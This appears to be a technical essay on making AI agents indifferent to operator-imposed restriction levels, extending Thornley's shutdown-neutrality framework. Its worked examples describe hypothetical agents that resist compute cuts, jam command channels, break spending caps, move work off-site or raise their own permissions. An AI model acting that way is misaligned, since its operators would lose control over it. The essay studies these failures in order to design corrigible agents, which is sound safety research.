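An agent that maximises the expected number of invoices resists, because resisting gives (0.1 × 2) + (0.9 × 9) = 8.3 and accepting gives (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = 3.7. A level-neutral agent compares the options one level at a time. Accepting is better if the agent ends up restricted (3 against 2) or at full power (10 against 9), so it accepts. It would still accept if full power yielded a million invoices, provided that resisting produced fewer invoices than accepting at each level.

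By the same reasoning, the paperclip agent in the previous section, which made five paperclips per timestep at full power and one after a cut, would not resist if it were level-neutral. If the cut goes ahead, the agent makes six paperclips in total by accepting and five by resisting. If the cut doesn't go ahead, it makes ten by accepting and nine by resisting. The length-neutral agent resisted because it could prefer nine paperclips at full power to six at reduced power, but a level-neutral agent has no preference between those two outcomes.

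Real agents usually have more than two options, so Thornley adds Maximality: an agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the options that remain. Suppose that for every way of resisting a restriction, there is a way of accepting it that is better at some level and worse at none. Then a level-neutral agent never resists. Thornley's result for shutdown has the same form, and the proof again does not use length. Whether such a way of accepting usually exists is a separate question about the agent's circumstances.

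Maximality can also lead to resistance. Suppose the invoice agent has a third option, moving its work to another company's servers, where it would process 2,000 invoices if restricted and 12,000 if not. At one restriction level this is worse than accepting the cut, and at the other it is better, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Without a further rule for weighing levels against each other, the agent would sometimes move its work and sometimes accept the cut.

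### Can an action rule out a level?

Neutrality applies only when the available options give positive probability to the same cells. If accepting made the restricted level certain and resisting made the full level certain, a level-neutral agent would have no preference between accepting and resisting, so it would choose at random and sometimes resist.

Thornley argues that competent agents never face choices like this between lengths, because they are never certain that an action rules out a length. His argument is about beliefs in general, so it applies to restriction levels too. If operators revoke an agent's password for a database, the agent shouldn't be certain that it has lost access, since an administrator may have forgotten to apply the change. It also shouldn't be certain that an attempt to keep its access will succeed. The probabilities that it still has access and that the attempt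 will fail can be tiny, because Neutrality doesn't depend on their size.

An agent's knowledge of its past restriction levels isn't a problem for the argument. By the third timestep, the agent may give zero probability to every schedule in which it was restricted at the first timestep. But it gives those schedules zero probability whichever action it is considering, so its options still share the same cells.

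The argument can fail, however, if a level is defined by the agent's own actions. Suppose operators define the first level as spending less than $100 and the second as spending $100 or more. An agent that spends $150 is at the second level by definition, so it rightly gives the first level zero probability. If it stays under the $100 cap, the first level remains possible. The two options therefore share only some of their possible levels, or none, so the agent has no preference between them and will sometimes break the cap. The shutdown signal doesn't raise this problem because the agent receives it from outside. For the argument to apply to restrictions, a level must likewise depend on something the agent can influence but can't settle by definition, such as a signal from its operators.

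Very unlikely levels can also cause trouble. Suppose operators give the invoice agent unlimited computing power once in a million months, and in such a month it would process 31,000 invoices if it had resisted the cut and 30,000 if it had accepted. Accepting is then no longer at least as good at every level, so Neutrality doesn't require it, however unlikely the exception is. An agent that treated this level as impossible would avoid the problem, but it might also treat a level as impossible after one action and not after another, and then choose between the actions at random.

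### Money pumps and plans made in advance

The objection that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable also applies to restriction levels. Suppose an agent starts with full access and 10,000 invoices. It has no preference between this and restricted access with 3,000 invoices, so it might swap. It also has no preference between restricted access with 3,000 and full access with 9,000, so it might swap again. It now has full access again, but 1,000 fewer invoices than it started with. This kind of argument is known as a money pump. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses one to defend completeness, then relies on completeness to defend other standard conditions on rational preference.

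In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies that the agent's preferences permit these swaps but don't force it to make them. Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which an agent picks from the plans it currently finds acceptable and avoids any that is worse than another acceptable plan that was available earlier. An agent that gave up full access with 10,000 invoices would therefore refuse full access with 9,000. Petersen proves that, under stated assumptions, agents following the rule neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains. The proofs cover agents that reconsider their plans at each step and agents that reason backwards from the end. The result is easiest to prove for *resolute* agents, which choose a plan at the start and carry it out even if they would later prefer another.

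The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who together with David Lorell had argued that agents with preferential gaps follow inferior strategies, doubted that this reply was enough. Once the agent has swapped full access for restricted access, it reliably refuses to swap back for 9,000 invoices. That looks like a preference for the restricted level, at least in Thornley's behavioural sense. Petersen calls this loss of preferential gaps *trammelling*, and argues that it is merely apparent when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. A hungry and thirsty mule might set off at random towards either hay or water. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay from the start.

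Petersen proves a limit on trammelling for agents that discover new choices as they go. Their choice is guaranteed to stay arbitrary among at least as many options as there are comparability classes. With four restriction levels, that would mean at least four options, one from each level. But the proof assumes there are no chance events, and realistic choices about restrictions involve them.

Wentworth's main concern was that an agent might randomly pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. The fact that it could equally have picked another plan wouldn't help the operators. Petersen agreed that preferential gaps don't make an agent safe by themselves, and relied on the rest of Thornley's proposal to prevent such behaviour.

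But while Petersen's theorems about uncertain choices help to defend gaps between levels, they don't establish that neutral agents avoid these losses or are safe from exploitation. In the theorems, a set of utility functions represents an agent's incomplete preferences, and the agent prefers one option to another only when the functions agree. For the invoice agent, some functions would assign high utility to full access and rank resisting above accepting, while others would rank accepting higher. The agent would then have no preference between the two, whereas Neutrality requires it to accept.

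Suppose, for example, that busy and quiet months are equally likely, and the agent has an even chance of being restricted in either. At full power it processes 20,000 invoices in a busy month and 8,000 in a quiet one. When restricted, it processes 2,000 in a busy month and 6,000 in a quiet one. By giving up 1,000 invoices, it can raise the probability of whichever restriction level it chooses to 0.9.

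Once the agent knows whether the month is busy or quiet, it won't give up 1,000 invoices to change its restriction level, because that would leave it with fewer invoices at each level. But if it chooses a plan before it knows, it could plan to give them up for full power in busy months and for restriction in quiet ones. The table compares the average number of invoices at each level, in thousands.

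| Plan | Full | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay | (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 8) = 14 | (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 6) = 4 |
| Pay in both kinds of month | (0.9 × 19) + (0.1 × 7) = 17.8 | (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 5) = 4.6 |

Paying gives better results at both restriction levels, because months at full power are now mostly busy and restricted months are mostly quiet. An agent that applies Neutrality to whole plans must therefore choose to pay. If it is also resolute, it will carry out the plan and resist restriction in every busy month. So choosing a plan and sticking to it, which is the easiest way to protect an agent from money pumps, could make the agent resist restriction.

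Thornley discusses a similar problem for shutdown, in which an agent builds a robot in advance to make early shutdown less likely if the agent's prospects turn out to be good. In his example, a cost of $1 is enough to deter the agent. He also expects neutral agents to choose the cheapest way of committing themselves, which will probably be obvious to their operators. Losses can deter the invoice agent too, but the plan would become worse at either level only if the agent had to give up more than 1,600 invoices each month.

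An agent that makes a new decision each month and can't bind itself in advance would not resist in this example. It could still avoid the earlier sequence of swaps by refusing any option worse than one it had already turned down. For operators, this is a safer way to avoid money pumps than resolute choice, even though the agent forgoes a plan it would have preferred before the month began.

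## What should count as a restriction level?

An agent's capacity can change more often than in the invoice examples. Operators can cut its computing power on Monday, restore it on Wednesday and take away its email on Friday. The agent may also buy a tool or lose one by accident. Trainers therefore have to decide which facts about a run determine its cell.

A level-neutral agent still has preferences between runs in the same cell. If it is more restricted in one of those runs than in another, it may give something up to get the less restricted one. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the possible ways to sort runs into cells. The invented cases below apply Thornley's definition of Neutrality to each sorting in turn.

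### What the agent can actually do

One option is to sort runs by *actual capacity*, meaning what the agent can do. An agent neutral about its actual capacity would not sacrifice anything to resist a restriction, but it also wouldn't do so to gain useful capacity.

Suppose an agent can give up one unit of value to buy a tool. The tool will probably work, and there is a small chance that the agent will get similar capacity without buying the tool. The table gives the value the agent would produce in each case.

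| Option | High capacity | Low capacity | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 19 (probability 0.95) | 9 (probability 0.05) | 18.5 |
| Don't buy | 20 (probability 0.05) | 10 (probability 0.95) | 10.5 |

Not buying the tool is better at each level, so Neutrality requires the agent not to buy it, even though buying it would add 8 units of expected value. The numbers follow the same pattern as those for the invoice agent that accepted a cut. Resisting a restriction and buying a tool both mean giving something up to make high capacity more likely, so an agent that is neutral about actual capacity does neither.

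The agent would also stop protecting itself from damage. If "working" and "disabled" were separate cells, and waiting still carried some risk of a collision, Thornley's rubbish-collecting robot would walk into the traffic. It would get 4 by crossing and 3 by waiting if it ended up working, and nothing either way if it ended up disabled. Such an agent also wouldn't spend a minute stopping a thief from unplugging its processors.

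A more precise measure of capacity would not solve this problem. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines POWER, which is based on how well an agent acting optimally could do from a given state, averaged over a range of goals. A useful tool increases POWER, so an agent neutral about POWER would not give anything up to get one. POWER could also stay the same after a cut in computing power, which may leave the best course of action unchanged but make the agent worse at finding it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens, averaged over the states it meets while following its own policy. This average depends on the agent's choices, so an agent might move to a lower level just by leaving its browser closed.

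### What its operators have commanded

The alternative is to sort runs by *commanded level*, the level that the operators set with an explicit signal. Neither buying a tool nor being hit by a car changes this level. In the tool example, the agent can therefore compare the two expected values directly, and it buys the tool. Likewise, the robot waits for the road to clear.

As with Thornley's shutdown signal, the level should change only when the agent receives the order. If it changed as soon as the operators sent the order, the agent could jam the channel and stop the order from taking effect without altering its commanded level. Jamming and not jamming would lead to the same cell, so the agent would jam whenever the extra output was worth the effort. If the level changes only on receipt, jamming shifts probability from one level to another, and a level-neutral agent won't spend effort on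 that. The agent might still receive the order and then work around it, which is a separate problem.

The signal should also be easy to recognise, because trainers would need to tell whether the restriction level had changed in every run they rewarded. An entry in a permissions record gives a definite answer. Thorstad replaces the shutdown button with any request to shut down, however someone makes it. This is closer to what people want, since a person who shouts "stop" expects the agent to stop, but it would make runs hard to sort. For example, it is unclear whether a manager who writes "go easy on the customer database this week" has lowered the agent's access. If only recorded changes counted, level-neutrality would not cover informal requests, so the agent would need ordinary training in following instructions to handle them.

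### Permissions the agent chooses

Agents can often set some of their own permissions. An agent might switch on a browser, ask for a database password, or use its budget to rent extra processors.

The experiments on length include a similar choice. Cullen and colleagues train simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where moving onto a button delays the agent's shutdown by a set number of timesteps. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button. An agent scores highest on their measure of neutrality if it presses the button half the time. This is reasonable in training, because the trainers want the agent to learn to choose randomly between lengths. But if every permission an agent chose for itself counted as a restriction level, an office agent might switch on its browser in half its runs, whether or not the task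 required it.

It is better to treat the commanded level as a ceiling. The operators set the most computing power, access and money that the agent may have, and the agent decides how much of this to use for the task. If the ceiling is $500 a month for processors, a run that uses $50 and one that uses $450 can be in the same cell. Lowering the ceiling to $100 would change the cell. An agent that then spent $150 would be breaking the limit, but it would still be at the $100 level.

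A ceiling also lets an agent be cautious. Thorstad drops Thornley's requirement that agents not try to cause their own shutdown, because he doesn't assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A level-neutral agent won't give anything up to have its ceiling lowered. But if its goals include avoiding accidental deletions, it can work in read-only mode without changing its ceiling.

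This arrangement becomes less reliable if the agent can raise the ceiling itself. An agent that manages a company's computer accounts may be able to edit its own account. It won't go to any trouble to edit it if it is level-neutral and unsure whether the edit will take effect. But it might raise its own access by accident while resetting everyone's permissions to a default. Neutrality doesn't rule this out, just as it didn't rule out the paperclip agent building a factory on top of the shutdown button. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the agent's own permissions in a record it has no authority to change.

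### When the level changes during a run

Operators can change the commanded level several times during a run, so trainers also have to decide which features of the sequence matter. Suppose an agent runs for four timesteps and makes five paperclips per timestep at full power, or one when restricted. Its operators plan to leave it at full power for the first timestep and restrict it for the other three, which would yield 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 paperclips. The agent can interfere with this plan, but doing so loses it one paperclip. To keep the arithmetic short, each case below keeps the feature that defines the cell fixed, so the agent chooses the larger total.

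Operators who care mainly about how restricted the agent is at the end might sort runs by the *final level*. The agent would then have no reason to give up paperclips to change its final level, but it could delay the cut until the last timestep and still end up restricted. That would yield 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 − 1 = 15 paperclips instead of 8. It would also give up paperclips to avoid a temporary restriction mid-run, since it would finish at full power either way.

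The *time of the first cut* is closer to Thornley's use of length. An agent that is neutral about this time won't give up paperclips to avoid or delay the first cut. But once the cut has happened, nothing the agent does can change the cell. If it could give up one paperclip to trick its operators into restoring full power at the third timestep, it would do so, because it would make 5 + 1 + 5 + 5 − 1 = 15 paperclips. If there were more than two levels, it would also give up paperclips to make the first cut less severe and to prevent further cuts.

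Trainers could instead use the *time spent at each level*. This deals with reversals, because an agent that gets a restriction lifted early spends more time at full power. In the paperclip case, the agent would then have no reason to give up output to change when it is restricted, since a restriction reduces output equally at every timestep. But some work is more urgent at certain times. At full power, the invoice agent processes 20,000 invoices in a busy month and 8,000 in a quiet one, but when restricted it processes only 2,000 and 6,000. Suppose its operators plan to restrict it for one month out of four, and choose the only busy month because mistakes are most likely then. It would process 2 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 26 thousand invoices. If they restricted it in a quiet month instead, it would process 20 + 6 + 8 + 8 = 42 thousand. Both plans include three months at full power and one restricted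 month, so the agent would give up almost 16,000 invoices to change the timing.

The *average level* leaves the same problem with timing and adds another. Suppose operators number the levels from 0 to 3, and the agent's output per timestep at these levels is 0, 1, 4 and 9. Two timesteps at level 2 produce 8, while one at level 3 and one at level 1 produce 10 with the same average level. The agent would give up resources to exchange a steady, moderate restriction for a short period at full power, which may be what its operators wanted to prevent.

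The remaining candidate is the *full history*, which is the commanded level at every timestep, in order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' schedules of contexts work this way. Avoiding, delaying, reversing, or softening a restriction all change the history. The agent has no preference between different histories, so it can't gain by giving something up to make any of these changes. In the paperclip case, interfering leaves it with one paperclip fewer whatever the history turns out to be. It makes 7 instead of 8 if the cut goes ahead as planned, and 19 instead of 20 if the cut never comes. The agent therefore doesn't interfere, although the exceptions from the shutdown case still apply, such as when interfering wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

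Any sorting that ignores part of the history will put at least two different histories in the same cell. If the agent can achieve more under one of them, it has a reason to spend effort bringing that one about. Operators may accept this in some cases. For example, a company that restricts its agent during routine maintenance might be glad if the agent worked to get the maintenance moved to a quieter month.

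### The number of histories

With *k* levels and *T* timesteps, there are *k*ᵀ possible histories, so four levels over ten timesteps give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. If the level can only fall during a run, a history depends only on how many timesteps the agent spends at each level. Four levels over ten timesteps then give (13 × 12 × 11)/6 = 286 histories. The table compares the number of cells under each sorting, with "never" counted as a possible time for the first cut.

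| Sorting | Levels can rise and fall | Levels can only fall |
|---|---|---|
| Final level | 4 | 4 |
| Time of first cut | 11 | 11 |
| Average level | 31 | 31 |
| Time spent at each level | 286 | 286 |
| Full history | 1,048,576 | 286 |

The agent must lack a preference between trajectories in any two different cells. With 286 histories there are 40,755 pairs of cells, and with 1,048,576 there are about 550 billion. Trainers could present only a tiny fraction of these pairs and would have to rely on the agent to treat the rest the same way.

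Having so many histories also complicates ordinary decisions. Under Neutrality+, an agent adds up its utilities across cells, so trainers have to settle how much a dollar counts in each one. For lengths, Thornley proposes a method called the Ramsey Yardstick. Trainers make the agent indifferent between two lotteries, each with an even chance of a short run or a long one. One lottery pays $1 only if the run is short, and the other pays $1 only if it is long. An extra dollar then counts equally at both lengths. Thornley proves that, given certain conditions on the agent's preferences, one such comparison is enough to fix the relative scale for two lengths. By the same method, trainers would need 285 comparisons for 286 histories and more than a million for the full set, unless the agent learned a general rule from fewer examples.

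The simplest rule would make a dollar count equally in every history. The agent would then act as if all 1,048,576 histories were equally likely, which is the same as expecting its operators to pick a level at random at every timestep. Only four of these histories keep the same level throughout, so the agent would put too little effort into work that needs a steady level of access. Trainers could correct for this by making a dollar count for more in the histories they consider realistic, as Thornley proposes for lengths.

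Operators could limit the number of histories by never raising the level during a run. To restore an agent's capacity, they would shut it down and start a new run at a higher level, so lifting a temporary spending cap would interrupt its work. This might also give the agent a new reason to interfere. If it cared how many paperclips the next run produced, it could spend resources to influence that run's level, because doing so would not change the history of the current run.

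Thornley's sorting by length is the simplest case of sorting by full history. There are only two levels, on and off, and "off" is permanent, so *T* timesteps allow *T* + 1 histories, one for each timestep at which the shutdown signal could arrive and one in which it never does. Sorting by the time of the first cut, the time spent at each level or the average level produces the same *T* + 1 cells. Trainers have to choose between these sortings only when there are intermediate levels or the agent can regain what it has lost.

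This also means trainers don't need to sort by length separately, because they can include "off" as the lowest level. If one of four levels is a permanent "off" and the agent can move freely among the other three, there are 88,573 histories over ten timesteps.

### Restrictions of different kinds

Computing power, access and money have no natural common scale, but the proof of Neutrality doesn't use the order of the levels. Trainers can therefore treat each combination of settings, such as "half computing power, no email, $100 cap", as a separate level.

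Giving each combination a single severity score would be simpler, but the agent could then have a reason to swap one restriction for another with the same score. Suppose an invoice agent has been emailing the wrong customers, and its operators plan to take away its email. They score this as equal in severity to removing half its processors. The agent would process 5,000 invoices without email, because it could no longer ask suppliers about errors, and 9,000 with half its processors. Since both restrictions have the same score, they lead to the same cell, and within a cell the agent prefers to process more invoices. It would give up almost 4,000 invoices to lose the processors instead, and it would then go on emailing the wrong customers.

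Keeping the combinations separate avoids this but increases the number of histories. If operators can grant or withdraw each of three permissions, there are eight combinations, and 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 histories over ten timesteps. If operators can only withdraw permissions during a run, each permission has 11 possible histories, and the three together have 11³ = 1,331. Trainers can't reduce the number by sorting runs by just one permission, because the agent could then give up reward to keep the other two.

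Trainers would also have to anticipate the kinds of restriction that operators might use. Suppose a company starts to require human approval for refunds after training. If runs aren't sorted by whether approval is required, runs with and without this rule fall in the same cell, and the agent may resist the rule for the same reason that the length-neutral agent resisted a cut in its computing power. Even a kind of restriction that trainers anticipate may have too many settings to list. A spending cap could be $100, $101 or any other amount, so trainers would have to group some amounts together.

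## How finely must restriction levels be divided?

Suppose trainers put every commanded level from 50% to 100% of full computing power in one cell, and every level below 50% in another. An agent produces one unit of output for each percentage point of computing power, so it produces 100 units at full power and 60 at 60%. Its operators plan to cut its power from 100% to 60%, and the agent can stop them by giving up 5 units, which would leave it with 95 instead of 60. Both outcomes lie in the same cell, so the agent is free to prefer 95 units, and it resists the cut.

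The same agent would accept a deeper cut. If the operators planned to go down to 40%, resisting would leave the agent with 35 units instead of 40 if the cut went ahead, and 95 instead of 100 if it didn't. Resisting is worse in both cells, so a level-neutral agent doesn't resist. Operators who noticed this might cut the agent's power further than they needed to, to get it across the boundary. But if a cut to below 50% was certain, the agent would still give up almost 10 units to have its power cut to just under 50% instead of 40%.

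### Narrower cells

To avoid a cut within a cell, the agent would give up at most the difference between its output at the top of the cell and its output at the bottom. Narrower cells reduce this amount but increase the number of cells. The table assumes that cells have equal width and that operators set the level once per run.

| Number of cells | Most the agent would give up (units) | Pairs of cells |
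|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | 25 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 1 | 4,950 |

Training the agent to dislike resisting could offset the remaining incentive. With ten cells, the aversion would have to outweigh 10 units of output, compared with 100 if there were no division into levels.

Output doesn't always rise evenly with capacity, though. If a program needs at least 80% of the agent's computing power to run, a cell from 75% to 85% includes both levels where the program fails and levels where it runs. Trainers could put a boundary at 80%, but the agent's next task might have a different threshold.

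Operators could avoid the problem by using only a few settings, such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If each setting has its own cell, levels never vary within a cell, and four cells are enough. Operators could no longer make a 10% cut, which may not matter much for computing power but could for a budget. Each extra setting also multiplies the number of possible histories.

### Neutrality+ and the Ramsey Yardstick

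The number of cells also affects decisions that have nothing to do with resistance. When one option is better at some levels and worse at others, Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and the agent needs Neutrality+. Thornley states this condition for lengths. With restriction levels in their place, the agent reliably chooses lottery X over lottery Y whenever

- X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of levels, and
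- Σ*u*ᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ*u*ᵢ(Yᵢ), where the sums run over those levels.

Here Xᵢ is what X gives conditional on level *i*, and *u*ᵢ is the agent's utility function for that level. The sums don't include the probabilities of the levels, but they still reflect uncertainty within a level, because *u*ᵢ(Xᵢ) is an expected utility.

Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences within each length satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function can represent them. The axioms don't fix the zero or the unit of each function, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Changing a function's zero doesn't affect Neutrality+, because it adds the same amount to both sums, but changing its unit can change which sum is larger.

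The Ramsey Yardstick fixes the units. Take two outcomes at level 1, X₁ and Y₁, and two at level 2, X₂ and Y₂. According to the Yardstick,

*u*₁(X₁) − *u*₁(Y₁) = *u*₂(X₂) − *u*₂(Y₂)

if and only if the agent is indifferent between the lotteries ½X₁ + ½Y₂ and ½Y₁ + ½X₂. The first lottery has X₁ where the second has Y₁, and Y₂ where the second has X₂. If the agent is indifferent, what it gains at one level must exactly balance what it loses at the other.

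In the earlier example, where each lottery pays $1 in only one of the two cells, choosing randomly between the lotteries doesn't prove that the agent is indifferent, because it might have a preferential gap. Trainers must also get it to reliably choose whichever lottery they improve, for instance by raising its payment to $2.

The method is named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) explains that Ramsey found a way to work out an agent's utilities without already knowing its probabilities, then inferred the probabilities from the agent's bets. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a middling prize *m* for certain and a gamble that pays the best prize *b* if event *E* happens and the worst prize *w* otherwise. If it maximises expected utility, its probability for *E* must be (*u*(*m*) − *u*(*w*))/(*u*(*b*) − *u*(*w*)). An agent that satisfies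 Neutrality+ may have accurate beliefs about how likely each restriction level is, but it weighs levels against each other using the units its trainers chose instead of those beliefs.

### Why the agent adds up its utilities

Suppose plan A is worth 10 at full capacity and nothing when the agent is restricted, while plan B is worth 4 at either level. Plan A has the higher total, 10 against 8, so Neutrality+ requires the agent to choose it. Thornley's proof, applied to this case, compares the plans through two intermediate lotteries, each with an even chance of either level:

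1. One lottery is worth 9 at full capacity and nothing when restricted. Plan A is better at full capacity and no worse when restricted, so by Neutrality the agent prefers plan A.
2. Another lottery is worth 5 at full capacity and 4 when restricted. Compared with the first, it loses 4 at one level and gains 4 at the other, so by the Ramsey Yardstick the agent is indifferent between them.
3. The second lottery is better than plan B at full capacity (5 against 4) and equal to it when restricted, so by Neutrality the agent prefers the lottery.

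Transitive preferences carry over from one step to the next, so the agent prefers plan A to plan B. The real probabilities don't matter, because Neutrality allows the proof to replace them with even chances.

With more than two levels, the proof has to move utility between two of them without changing the others. Thornley therefore assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries with the same probabilities over lengths, it stays indifferent when each becomes part of a larger lottery that is otherwise identical. Like transitivity, this seems reasonable to expect of a competent agent, and neither condition depends on what the cells represent.

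Neutrality+ leaves no preferential gaps among options that share the same finite set of possible levels, so an agent that only faces such options in deployment has complete preferences over them. Thornley describes the role of incomplete preferences as vital but indirect. Trainers create the gaps by offering the agent choices between different lengths, and the gaps later lead it to ignore how likely each length is.

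### Splitting a level

Suppose the trainers divide the restricted level into three, perhaps because operators want to choose between 25%, 50% and 75% of full power. Plan A is still worth nothing at any restricted level, and plan B is still worth 4 at every level.

| Cells | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Full and restricted | 10 + 0 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Full and three restricted levels | 10 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
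| The same four, with each restricted level scaled by a third | 10 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 4 + 4/3 + 4/3 + 4/3 = 8 |

Splitting the restricted level makes the agent switch to plan B, although neither plan has changed. The agent acts as if full capacity had a probability of one half when there are two equally weighted cells, and one quarter when there are four. Plan A has the higher expected value only if this probability is above 0.4. If full capacity is in fact 90% likely, plan A has an expected value of 9 and plan B has 4, so the split more than halves the agent's expected value.

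Scaling gains at each restricted level to a third of their value restores plan A. Thornley describes this kind of adjustment for lengths. To make an agent act as if one length were half as likely as another, trainers give an extra $1 at the first length the same weight as an extra 50 cents at the second. Here, they would give an extra $3 at each restricted level the same weight as an extra $1 at full capacity.

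This correction works for plans that do equally well at all three restricted levels, but not for every plan. Suppose plan C is worth 12 at 75% power and nothing at any other level, and the agent is 90% confident that any restriction will be to 75%. With a single restricted cell, plan C is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which beats plan A's 10. With three cells scaled by a third, it is worth only 12/3 = 4, because the finer division uses fixed weights instead of the agent's knowledge of which restriction is likely. Trainers could give the 75% level more weight, but the agent wouldn't adjust that weight if the operators' habits changed.

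Splitting a level can also change whether an agent resists. In the earlier example where the invoice agent very occasionally gets unlimited computing power, accepting a cut yields 3,000 invoices if restricted, 10,000 at full power and 30,000 with unlimited power. Resisting yields 2,000, 9,000 and 31,000. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, but under Neutrality+ with equal weights the agent accepts, because accepting scores 43,000 and resisting scores 42,000. If trainers split the unlimited level into three cells with the same payoffs, accepting scores 103,000 and resisting scores 104,000, so the agent resists. Weighting each new cell by a third makes it accept again, and a much smaller weight would better reflect how rarely the agent gets unlimited power.

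When accepting is better at some level and worse at none, it has the higher total under any positive weights, so the choice of weights can't cause resistance. Poor weights therefore make the agent less useful, but they make it less safe only in cases that Neutrality doesn't settle.

How restriction levels are divided also affects what trainers aim for. If they wanted an agent to choose evenly at random among the levels, as the existing training does for lengths, the agent would choose full power half the time with two levels and a quarter of the time with four.

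### Continuous levels

Thornley's proof of Neutrality+ requires a finite set of possible lengths. With infinitely many, the sums across lengths may have no finite value. Suppose a spending cap can be any whole number of dollars, with no upper limit. A plan worth 5 at every cap is better than one worth 4 at every cap, but both sums are infinite.

Thornley notes that careful scaling can handle infinitely many lengths. If the first cap has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the weights add up to 1, and the two plans score 5 and 4. But if a plan's value doubled from each cap to the next, every term in the sum would be the same size, and the total would again be infinite. Trainers would have to limit how fast utility can grow, or make the weights shrink faster.

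A continuous scale raises a different problem. If computing power can take any value between 0% and 100%, and the agent's beliefs are spread smoothly over that range, the agent gives each exact value a probability of zero. Neutrality compares options only at levels with positive probability, so here it doesn't rule out anything.

A continuous version would replace the sum with an integral, ∫*w*(*x*)*u*ₓ(Xₓ)d*x*, where *w*(*x*) is the weight at level *x*. It would also have to replace the requirement that options share the same possible levels. A natural substitute is that neither option rules out any range of levels that the other leaves possible. But Thornley's proof doesn't establish this version, because it moves utility between levels in a finite number of steps. Trainers also couldn't use the Ramsey Yardstick on every pair of levels, so they would need the agent to learn a general rule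 for comparing utility across levels.

Even weights aren't neutral on a continuous scale either. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the agent has at least half of its full computing power and nothing otherwise, while plan B is always worth 4. If each percentage point from 1% to 100% gets the same weight, plan A scores about 5 and the agent chooses it. If each doubling of computing power gets the same weight instead, the range from 50% to 100% gets only about 15% of the total weight, so plan A scores about 1.5 and the agent chooses plan B. Engineers often think of computing power in doublings, so neither weighting is obviously right.

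In practice, the number of levels is finite, because operators allocate whole processors and set budgets in whole cents, but it can be very large. Even 101 settings, from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, give more than 10²⁰ possible histories over ten timesteps.

### Preferences between nearby levels only

Trainers might want to avoid sharp boundaries by giving an agent preferences between nearby restriction levels but none between distant ones. Such an agent could put effort into small changes in its capacity, as an efficient worker would, without resisting a severe restriction.

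If an agent's preferences are transitive, it can't have preferences between nearby restriction levels without also having them between distant ones. Suppose the agent can compare levels up to 15 points apart, and its output again equals its percentage of computing power. It prefers 100% to 85%, and 85% to 70%, so it must also prefer 100% to 70%, although these levels are 30 points apart. Adding further steps gives it a preference between 100% and 10%. It would also give up output to avoid being restricted. It prefers 95 units at full power to 85 units at 85%, and those to 70 units at 70%, so it would give up 5 units to avoid a 30-point cut.

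The argument needs preferences that run in the same direction. If the agent preferred 85% to both 100% and 70%, transitivity would imply nothing about how it compares 100% with 70%. But an agent with a favourite level would have a reason to resist any move away from it.

Dropping transitivity wouldn't help operators much. Suppose the agent has no preference between 100% and 70% when it compares them directly. By Maximality, it never chooses an option if it prefers another available one. If it can choose among all three levels, it therefore rejects 70% because it prefers 85%, and rejects 85% because it prefers 100%. It could also reverse a large cut in stages, giving up one unit to move from 70 units at 70% to 84 units at 85%, and another to reach 98 units at full power.

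### Limited and unlimited gaps

Economists and mathematicians have studied the opposite pattern, in which small differences don't matter but large ones do. *Double threshold orders* traces the use of thresholds in models of preference to work by Luce in 1956. In a semiorder, each option has a utility, and an agent prefers one option to another only if the first option's utility is higher by more than some threshold. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (Hamburger, McConnell and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons for using a threshold. Utilities may be uncertain, or someone may be unable to tell close values apart.

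In a semiorder, preference is transitive but lack of preference is not. With a threshold of 20 units, an agent has no preference between 100 and 85 or between 85 and 70, but it prefers 100 to 70. A semiorder is therefore coherent, unlike the previous design, but the agent still behaves in a way operators don't want. If it could avoid a cut from 100 to 60 by giving up 5 units, it would compare 95 with 60 and resist. If the cut were only to 85, it would have no preference between 95 and 85, so it would choose at random and sometimes resist.

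A threshold of this kind would also remove the usual deterrent to resisting. A neutral agent avoids resisting because it would end up slightly worse off at each restriction level. If a loss of 5 units is too small to give the agent a preference, the agent has no reason to avoid that loss.

Trainers could apply the threshold only between levels, so that the agent still cared about small losses within a level. This would create a *limited* preferential gap, which a large enough gain can overcome. Thornley's example of choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown probably involves a limited gap. You may have no preference between the two jobs at certain salaries, and an extra dollar a year might not change that, but an extra million probably would. POST requires *unlimited* gaps, where the agent has no preference between the longer trajectory and the shorter one, however much better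 the longer one becomes.

Limited gaps would fail when operators most need them, which is when a cut is severe or the agent is highly productive. Suppose an agent prefers an outcome at one level to an outcome at another exactly when the first produces over 50 more units. It would have no preference between 95 units at full power and 60 units at 60%. But it would prefer 95 units at full power to 10 units at 10%, so it would have a reason to resist a severe cut. If its output at every level were ten times higher, even the cut to 60% would reduce its output by 350 units, far more than 50.

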